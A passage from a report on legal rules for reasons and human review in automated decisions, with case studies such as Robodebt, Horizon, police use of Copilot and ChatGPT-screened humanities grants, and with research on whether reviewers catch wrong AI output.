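The statute does not expressly require the bank to give reasons for the refusal, but the draft rules would have. According to a summary on Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, the notice proposed in August would include the principal reasons for the decision and any relevant scores. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that a general reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough. The October draft kept the requirement to give the principal reasons and added a requirement to identify any factor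 that had automatically disqualified the person.

The applicant can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the bank's data attribute her brother's missed payments to her, she can have that corrected. She can also ask the bank to reconsider the refusal, but she cannot demand that it change the flag itself.

The definition of the review she can request nearly requires case reasons. A "meaningful human review" must be done by a trained person with authority to override the decision, who "considers relevant, available primary evidence" and "does not default to the system output". For the loan, that means reading the payslips and bank statements. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. That information could show that a letter about missed payments had produced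 the flag. The EU AI Act gave the officer no clear right to find this out.

The bank must provide this review only if the applicant asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August proposal would have required a reviewer who had not made the original decision, barred the use of automated tools to assist the review, and given the bank 45 days to complete it and respond. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules require a company that declines a review to justify its refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, and whether qualified staff are available.

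Organisations must keep records for at least three years after the decision, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. They must keep whatever is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The statute's examples are technical, such as version numbers and lists of software changes. But a bank that claims to have carried out a meaningful review would need some record of what the reviewer read and why she upheld the refusal. The bank has no similar reason to record how the officer first decided, unless it wants to show that the flag did not influence him.

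### Whether Colorado can enforce its law

Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final at the end of that month. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says the Attorney General still had to issue a formal opinion, after which the state would file and publish the rules. They become final 20 days after publication, so the state would have to publish them by 12 December to make them final when the law takes effect.

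A court order also delays enforcement. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Colorado law that SB 26-189 has since replaced, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. The federal Department of Justice joined the case. xAI and the Attorney General agreed to suspend enforcement, and the court approved their agreement without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Moore & Van Allen read the order as covering the new law too. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

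Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that the compliance date remains 1 January even if enforcement starts later. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and until the end of 2029 he must generally give companies 60 days to correct a fixable violation. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind the Attorney General later.

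### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender must either state them when it refuses her or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the express terms of Regulation B, it is too vague to say that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low. Telling her that the system flagged her as high risk would also be too vague.

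The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the officer refused the loan because repayments would take 42.5% of the applicant's income, he can use a phrase from the regulation's sample form, "excessive obligations in relation to income". If he refused it because of the flag, he must give the main factors behind the flag in the notice. He would breach the rule if he relied on the flag but cited the repayments, even if the 42.5% figure was correct.

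For scoring systems, the commentary describes ways to identify the main factors. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. This is easy when a system adds up points, but much harder when the effect of one input depends on the others, since different methods of analysis can then produce different lists of main factors.

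The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that a lender cannot avoid giving reasons because its model is too complex to explain. Nor can it choose the closest reason on the sample form if the real reason was different. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and circulars do not bind courts anyway. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute, the regulation and its commentary.

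These reasons can still fall well short of a justification. The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice may say only "length of residence". A lender must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but the lender does not have to defend using it.

Regulation B also comes closer than SB 26-189 to preserving the officer's own reasoning. For 25 months, lenders must generally keep a consumer loan application, the statement of reasons and any other written information they used to evaluate the application. An officer who does the sum on a notepad and throws the page away has arguably destroyed a record that the bank had to keep. However, the regulation does not require him to write down a sum he does in his head.

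In Colorado, the bank can combine the federal and state notices if the result meets both sets of requirements. If the tool materially influenced the refusal, the bank would have to add a description of the tool's role to the stated reason, "Excessive obligations in relation to income".

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device and does not need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the supplier does not intend them to rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however well its output is explained.

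This gives suppliers a choice similar to the one between case reasons and reliance reasons. A supplier can show doctors the patient's data and the medical evidence behind each recommendation, so that they can judge it for themselves. Otherwise the software is generally a device, and the supplier may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The bank's supplier doesn't face this choice in the United States, because a lender there can buy an opaque credit tool that no regulator has approved.

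The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It recommends that suppliers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of any clinical testing. Urgency can rule out the exemption, because a doctor who must act within minutes may have no time to review anything. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

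The test applies to what the supplier makes possible, so the software can still qualify if a doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation. Similarly, a credit tool can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act even if nobody ever uses its override button.

### Reasons an agency gave at the time

Federal courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A utility company's managers had bought shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, citing court decisions on managers' duties. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not consider other grounds the Commission put forward in court. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for reasons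 based on its own experience, and the Court accepted those reasons in 1947.

If the bank were a federal agency, this rule would prevent it from defending the refusal in court with a new reason. A colleague who opened the file after the complaint could show that repayments came to 42.5% of income, but the judge would disregard that reason because it played no part in the original decision. The agency could then decide the application again using that figure. The applicant might still be refused the loan, but somebody with authority would have had to consider her payslips.

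*Chenery* is less effective against reasons that an AI assistant wrote. Courts do not normally question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. An official who signs an assistant's draft without checking it has still given reasons when making the decision, and the court will examine whether those reasons are sound, not whether the official thought about them. The applicant can use the file to challenge a false claim about "irregular income", but if the draft happens to be correct, the court may never learn who or what produced it.

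The administrative record, which is the evidence that the agency considered, may not show this either. Agencies commonly leave internal drafts out of it. An assistant's summary of the evidence could count as material the agency considered, which belongs in the record, or as a draft, which usually does not. An agency that kept the assistant's output and the official's changes to it could at least show what the official contributed.

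### Directors who rely on experts

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, can defend some decisions solely on the ground that they relied on records or other people. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on information presented by officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's professional or expert competence.

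Software does not fit those words well, because it is not a person and has no profession. A director who privately asked an AI assistant whether to close a factory, and voted according to its answer, would have a weak claim to protection. The point seems untested in the Delaware courts.

Directors are in a better position if a person presents the output. A finance director who uses an assistant to prepare a forecast still presents it as an officer of the company, and a consultancy that submits an AI-drafted report is still an outside expert. The directors would then have to show good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect a board that had approved the sale of a company after a 20-minute oral presentation, without asking how the chief executive had arrived at the price. A board that knew its consultants had not checked the assistant's draft would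 have similar difficulty.

Directors who fall outside section 141(e) are not automatically liable. Delaware courts generally leave business decisions alone unless the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. A director who read the factory's accounts and can explain why it should close does not need protection for relying on anyone, so the lack of a rule for software matters most to directors who have no reasons of their own for the decision.

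### What each rule demands

The rules require different things, and an organisation can satisfy most of them even if no one had reasons specific to the case when it made the decision.

| Rule | When it applies | What it demands | How an organisation could comply without case reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on output to discipline or dismiss someone | Corroboration and a notice | Check the output against the tool's own data |
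| California privacy regulations | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | Notices, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal | Automate the decision for everyone who does not opt out |
| SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Notices, a review on request, and records for three years | Describe the tool's role, if nobody asks for a review |
| Regulation B | A lender refuses credit | The true principal reasons, and records for 25 months | List the factors that lowered the score |
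| FDA exemption | A supplier wants its software to avoid regulation as a device | A basis that clinicians can review | Supply the basis, even if clinicians do not read it |
| *Chenery* | A court reviews a federal agency's decision | Reasons stated at the time | Sign reasons that an assistant drafted, if they hold up |
| Section 141(e) | Someone challenges a decision by directors | Good-faith reliance on a suitable person | Rely on an expert's report |

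Of these rules, only Regulation B would give every refused loan applicant a reason for her own refusal, though that reason may only name an input to the model. Under Colorado's review, a person would read her payslips, but only if she asked after being refused. A Colorado applicant who used both could learn why the bank refused her and have a person with authority check whether the evidence supported the refusal.

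## Inquiries into decisions that nobody could justify

Official inquiries and lawsuits have examined several large failures in which organisations relied on a computer's output and could not justify the result. Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands and the Post Office's Horizon system in Britain all involved older software, not modern AI. Generative AI played a part in police advice about a football match in Birmingham, a consultancy report for the Australian government and the cancellation of humanities grants in the United States.

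### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used software to find people who might have to pay back welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and used the result to calculate a debt. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that this was not technically an AI system.

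Suppose a student had no income for the first 13 fortnights of the year and received benefits. She then found a job, stopped claiming and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She reported everything correctly. But her annual income of A$26,000, averaged over all 26 fortnights, came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

Her entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show. Centrelink therefore had no case reasons for the debt, and a colleague who later opened her file would have found none. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the public inquiry found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

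Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the department running Centrelink that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this. The inquiry found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading.

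Some people challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each one settled a single debt and left the method in place. In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. The court declared that the department had no material that could show she owed the money.

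A Federal Court judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government cancelled the debts and settled a class action. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

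Officials faced consequences much later. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the report* mentions a sealed chapter, parts of which the commissioner sent to the heads of government agencies. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

Sun sums up the inquiry's main message on automation as "There should have been a human in the loop." But in the scheme's first year, staff did much of the work by hand, using the same averages. A human reviewer would have helped only by obtaining payslips or refusing to raise a debt without them.

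The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The Australian Government accepted 56 of them, at least in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It did not accept the recommendation to end the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, although a misleading cabinet document had helped to start the scheme.

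### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits and treated many of them as fraudsters, often because of minor mistakes in their paperwork. From 2013 it used a statistical model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones for risk. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff were not told why an application had a high score.

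One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax ministry €2.75 million in 2021.

The model was only one cause of the affair. Officials also investigated childcare agencies and treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her own small share of the costs had to repay the entire benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €300, she owed €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

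An official could therefore often give case reasons for a demand by citing the rule, the missing €300 and the sum. He could have written an independent justification that left out the risk score, and a court would have accepted it. But the rule itself was the problem, and case reasons cannot make up for a bad rule.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost completely blacked out.

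Two members of parliament, journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a lawyer for some of the parents exposed the affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the authority.

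### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British Post Office branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted many of these cases.

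In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. So even a complete log of a branch's transactions was weak evidence of what the subpostmaster had done.

In 2021, the Court of Appeal came close to applying a test of independent justification. It asked whether Horizon's data had been essential to each prosecution and whether there was independent evidence that money was missing. It quashed 39 convictions and upheld three in which Horizon had not been essential. Parliament later quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without examining the evidence in each case.

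A change in the rules of evidence had made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon's records. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. In principle, once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who called the helpline 91 times about his accounts, lost a civil case in 2007 and faced a £321,000 bill for the Post Office's costs.

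In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that someone had apparently ordered staff to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's problems.

The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry suggested that any new rule exclude routine material, such as text messages and breath-test readings. The consultation closed that April. If the presumption survives, it will also help organisations that rely on newer software, because anyone who challenges an output in a criminal trial will need evidence of a fault in a system they cannot inspect.

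The public inquiry into Horizon reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By then the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, and police had opened a criminal investigation.

### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on crowd safety, recommended that Aston Villa give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. West Midlands Police had told the group that it preferred this option. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the force gave it a written report. The report described a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but the two clubs had not played each other.

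In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), listed eight inaccuracies in the report. An interviewee from the force told his inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The invented match first appeared eight days after the original advice, so it cannot explain that advice. Its importance depends on the second meeting, which the group's chair had described as a completely fresh look at the issue. The police watchdog, the IOPC, nevertheless says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban.

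Other AI-generated claims may have appeared earlier. On 9 October, the group's chair had asked the police for a clearer rationale, and a senior officer replied by letter the next day. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the members of parliament on the Home Affairs Committee, concludes that some of the questionable information in the officer's letter came from an AI search. The committee based its account of Copilot's role partly on confidential evidence, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which claims Copilot supplied.

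At least one of the errors seems to have had a different source. The force reported that 5,000 police officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, where there was violence around a Maccabi match in 2024. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. The force also wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said the person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter, whom pro-Palestinian activists had apparently thrown in.

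Most of the errors made the visiting supporters look more dangerous. Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Even if the force had checked the Copilot search and deleted the West Ham match, its report would still have been misleading.

The force had real reasons for treating the match as high-risk. It had reliable intelligence about local tension, including a call for people to "arm themselves", and it expected protests. But a threat to visiting supporters could justify protecting them as easily as excluding them. Police sometimes separate away supporters from other people, and the force had first planned for them to attend. In a video briefing for officers at the match, however, a commander said that the decision was specifically about the behaviour of the travelling fans. This was the part of the force's case with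 the weakest evidence, and the force had relied on it in public.

The force's reasoning was hard to reconstruct from its records. Nobody recorded the online meeting on 1 October at which Dutch commanders described the violence. The officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Cooke saw no evidence that officers had made notes at the time about several key documents. He could compare what the police told the group at different meetings only because those meetings were recorded. The force had also prepared the report without its intelligence lead, and some of the information never went through the usual intelligence checks.

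The errors came to light after *The Sunday Times* spoke to the Dutch police. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee in December that the reference to the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing days later. The committee found that staff had apparently used Copilot without authorisation and had not at first told him. It accepted that he had not meant to mislead, but criticised him for not finding out.

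Responsibility for the ban was also divided. The council issues the safety certificate, the advisory group made the recommendation and the police supplied most of the evidence. The elected police commissioner said the group was accountable and the ban was not a police decision. Cooke thought the force had presented its case so strongly that the group had little or no option but to agree. The committee also blamed the group, because the group could have compared the police account with published reports on Amsterdam.

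The decision first affected the supporters, who could not attend. Guildford retired in January 2026 (The Independent, *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*). He left with almost £60,000, according to Wood (2026), *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*. In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It is also investigating whether Guildford failed to check such an influential document properly. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

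### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the system that penalises jobseekers on benefits who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues on a subject outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from the Amato case, in which the government had conceded that a Robodebt claim was invalid.

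Deloitte issued a corrected version in October with 127 references instead of 141. The new version disclosed that the consultants had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, under the department's licence. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that this tool had produced the false references, though such errors are typical of language models. The firm repaid the last instalment of its fee.

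The department said that the corrections left the review's findings and recommendations unchanged. This could be true, because Deloitte had also examined the system itself, and the false references may have supported only background passages. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a method. A record linking each recommendation to its evidence would have settled the matter by letting readers check whether any depended on an invented source. Without such a record, the department was asking the public to trust the conclusions of a report whose sources it had not checked.

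The case is good evidence that neither Deloitte nor its client checked the references. No official inquiry has established who at Deloitte used the tool or who approved the text, so the case provides little evidence about why they didn't.

### Grants cancelled after a question to ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Judge McMahon (2026) ruled the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* and described the process in detail, using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

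President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant by how closely it related to DEI and similar subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, rechecked the grants that staff had considered unrelated. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether the grant related "at all" to DEI. He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

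Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses.

The output seems to have served more to justify cancelling grants than to help anyone choose between them. Fox testified that he wanted to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, and that the review aimed to find more grants to cancel. The NEH's acting chairman spoke of starting with "a clean slate". Some grant holders alleged that the government wanted to free up money for a statue garden, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

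The record of the output was unusually good. A spreadsheet of more than 1,100 rows listed ChatGPT's answers beside the descriptions, so the judge could see exactly what it had returned for the plastics project. But nobody had reasons for the individual cases, and the spreadsheet mainly made that easy to prove.

The person with legal authority had also not made the decisions. Congress gave authority over grants to the NEH's chairperson. DOGE had put the acting chairman's signature on the cancellation letters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

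The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judge rejected this argument, saying that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and did not excuse its conduct. Among these cases, this is the clearest judicial rejection of the defence that the system made the choice.

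The judge found that the government had violated the rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to cancel grants. Her ruling does not create a general rule against using ChatGPT. Officials who had read every application and cancelled the same grants because of their viewpoint would still have violated the Constitution.

The researchers and writers had already suffered much of the harm. Some had taken leave from their jobs because the grants required it. The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

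### Where the cases broke down

Most of these failures involved more than one of the problems that could arise in the loan case, such as missing reasons for an individual decision or a supplier's secrecy.

| Case | What the organisation relied on | Main break | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An averaged income | No evidence of fortnightly income, and legal warnings that did not stop the scheme | Benefit recipients, through tribunals and courts |
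| Dutch benefits | Risk scores and an all-or-nothing rule | Reviewers without the reasons for a score, and a harsh rule | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |
| Horizon | A shortfall in the accounts | No independent evidence of a loss, and fault records that defendants could not see | Subpostmasters, through a group lawsuit |
| West Midlands Police | AI searches and an inaccurate account of events in Amsterdam | Unchecked claims and missing notes | Journalists, members of parliament and inspectors |
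| Deloitte | References that did not exist | Unchecked sources | An academic |
| Humanities grants | One-line answers from ChatGPT | No reading of applications, and decisions by people without authority | Grant holders, through a lawsuit |

In every case, the people who exposed the failure were outside the team that had produced or used the output, and they usually had evidence of their own. Benefit recipients had payslips, the Dutch police knew what had happened in Amsterdam, and Rudge knew what his colleague had written. An internal reviewer who sees only the output has no comparable evidence, so organisations that want reviewers to catch mistakes would need to give them access to it.

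Inside knowledge of a problem was often not enough, because the people who understood it lacked a link to the people who could end it. Lawyers or officials at the Australian departments, the Dutch tax authority and the Post Office put serious concerns in writing years before the organisations accepted that they had been wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also examined why government lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner did not or could not stop that scheme.

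The errors from generative AI were easier to check than Horizon's. A subpostmaster could not test Horizon's code, but anyone could have looked up the West Ham match in a minute. That may only be because outsiders notice the obvious inventions. Far fewer readers would have caught an assistant misdescribing a real match or citing a real book for something it did not contain.

### What the cases cannot settle

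Six cases from four countries cannot show how often such failures happen. They became public because many people suffered, large sums were at stake or somebody had the time and skill to investigate. An error in refusing one person a loan would rarely lead to press coverage or a public inquiry. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many decisions organisations make with similar tools and then check a random sample, including decisions nobody had complained about.

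The evidence also varies in quality. Royal commissions can compel testimony, and McMahon relied on facts that neither side disputed. Cooke called his views preliminary and was inspecting the force's effectiveness, not judging individual officers.

The cases also cannot show whether better records would have prevented the harm, because an inquiry can establish that a record was missing but not what would have happened if it had existed. If the police report had named a source for every claim, a reader might have seen that Copilot was the only source for the West Ham match and looked it up. But that would have required somebody to record the source honestly and somebody else to read it. The Robodebt warnings were in writing, and ministers still received a misleading proposal.

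## Studies of whether reviewers notice wrong output

The EU and American rules on human oversight rely on reviewers to notice wrong output. Researchers have tested whether doctors, bankers, recruiters, law students and child-welfare staff do so. Reviewers usually catch some errors and miss others, and they seem to do best when they have other evidence they can check quickly. Training and explanations have helped less consistently.

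### How to measure noticing

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A credit officer makes an error of commission if he refuses an affordable loan because the system flagged the applicant, and an error of omission if he approves an unflagged applicant without noticing that her repayments exceed the bank's limit. Many experiments concentrate on commission because researchers can insert wrong advice and count how often people follow it.

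The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether reviewers notice wrong output. Suppose that at each of two banks, a tool flags 195 applicants, of whom 60 exceed the 40% limit on repayments. The other 135 flags are wrong. Officers at the first bank approve 10 of the 135 wrongly flagged applicants and none of the 60 who are over the limit. An officer at the second bank approves every third flagged applicant without opening a file. He overrides 65 flags, including 45 of the wrong ones, so he looks much better by this measure even though he noticed no errors and also approved 20 of the 60 applicants who were over the limit.

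A researcher can tell these banks apart only by comparing how often reviewers reject wrong output with how often they reject correct output. The rates are 7% and 0% at the first bank, and 33% for both at the second. Few researchers can make this comparison outside the laboratory, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

### The evidence up to 2024

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues quote his warning that the policies also create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for the harm. If Green is right, requiring a reviewer could be worse than requiring none, because a reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate.

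Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself by 0.23. For decisions between fixed options, which resemble a choice between granting and refusing a loan, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 standard deviations.

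The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI system were better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system was right 73% of the time, and the two together reached 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and the AI system scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

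Wilson and colleagues infer from this meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That reading is doubtful, because the losses are relative to the AI system's performance alone. People who judged hotel reviews with AI help still did far better than people without it. A bank that now relies on loan officers alone would therefore expect an AI tool to improve their accuracy. Where a bank already refuses loans automatically, adding an officer could reduce accuracy if the tool is more accurate than the officer.

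Clinical research has produced similar results. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of the 50 physicians had access to a language model. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 74%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that the model did well on its own, so the doctors evidently failed to use much of what it could have told them.

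All of these results are for overall accuracy. A reviewer can raise overall accuracy by accepting good advice and still miss every error, so the results are only a partial answer to Green.

### Bankers and recruiters with a discriminatory system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment close to the loan case, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers under time pressure and to play a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models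 ignored gender and nationality.

In 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made mock lending or hiring decisions, choosing one person from each of 12 pairs. About a third saw grades from a generic AI model, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third had no AI. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

The researchers told participants who had the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Participants followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias.

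The participants did not follow the system blindly. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic model still produced a discriminatory result because it pushed many choices slightly in the same direction. The participants' frequent overrides did not prevent this, since they overrode the fair model just as readily.

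Participants also had a financial reason to go along with the discrimination. In the researchers' tests, the generic lending model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had. The experiment therefore tests whether people resist a discriminatory output when following it earns them more, rather than whether they notice a factual mistake. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

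Presenting the study for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The participants could see how the model graded applicants and could override it, much as Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

### Doctors and others with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. They tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

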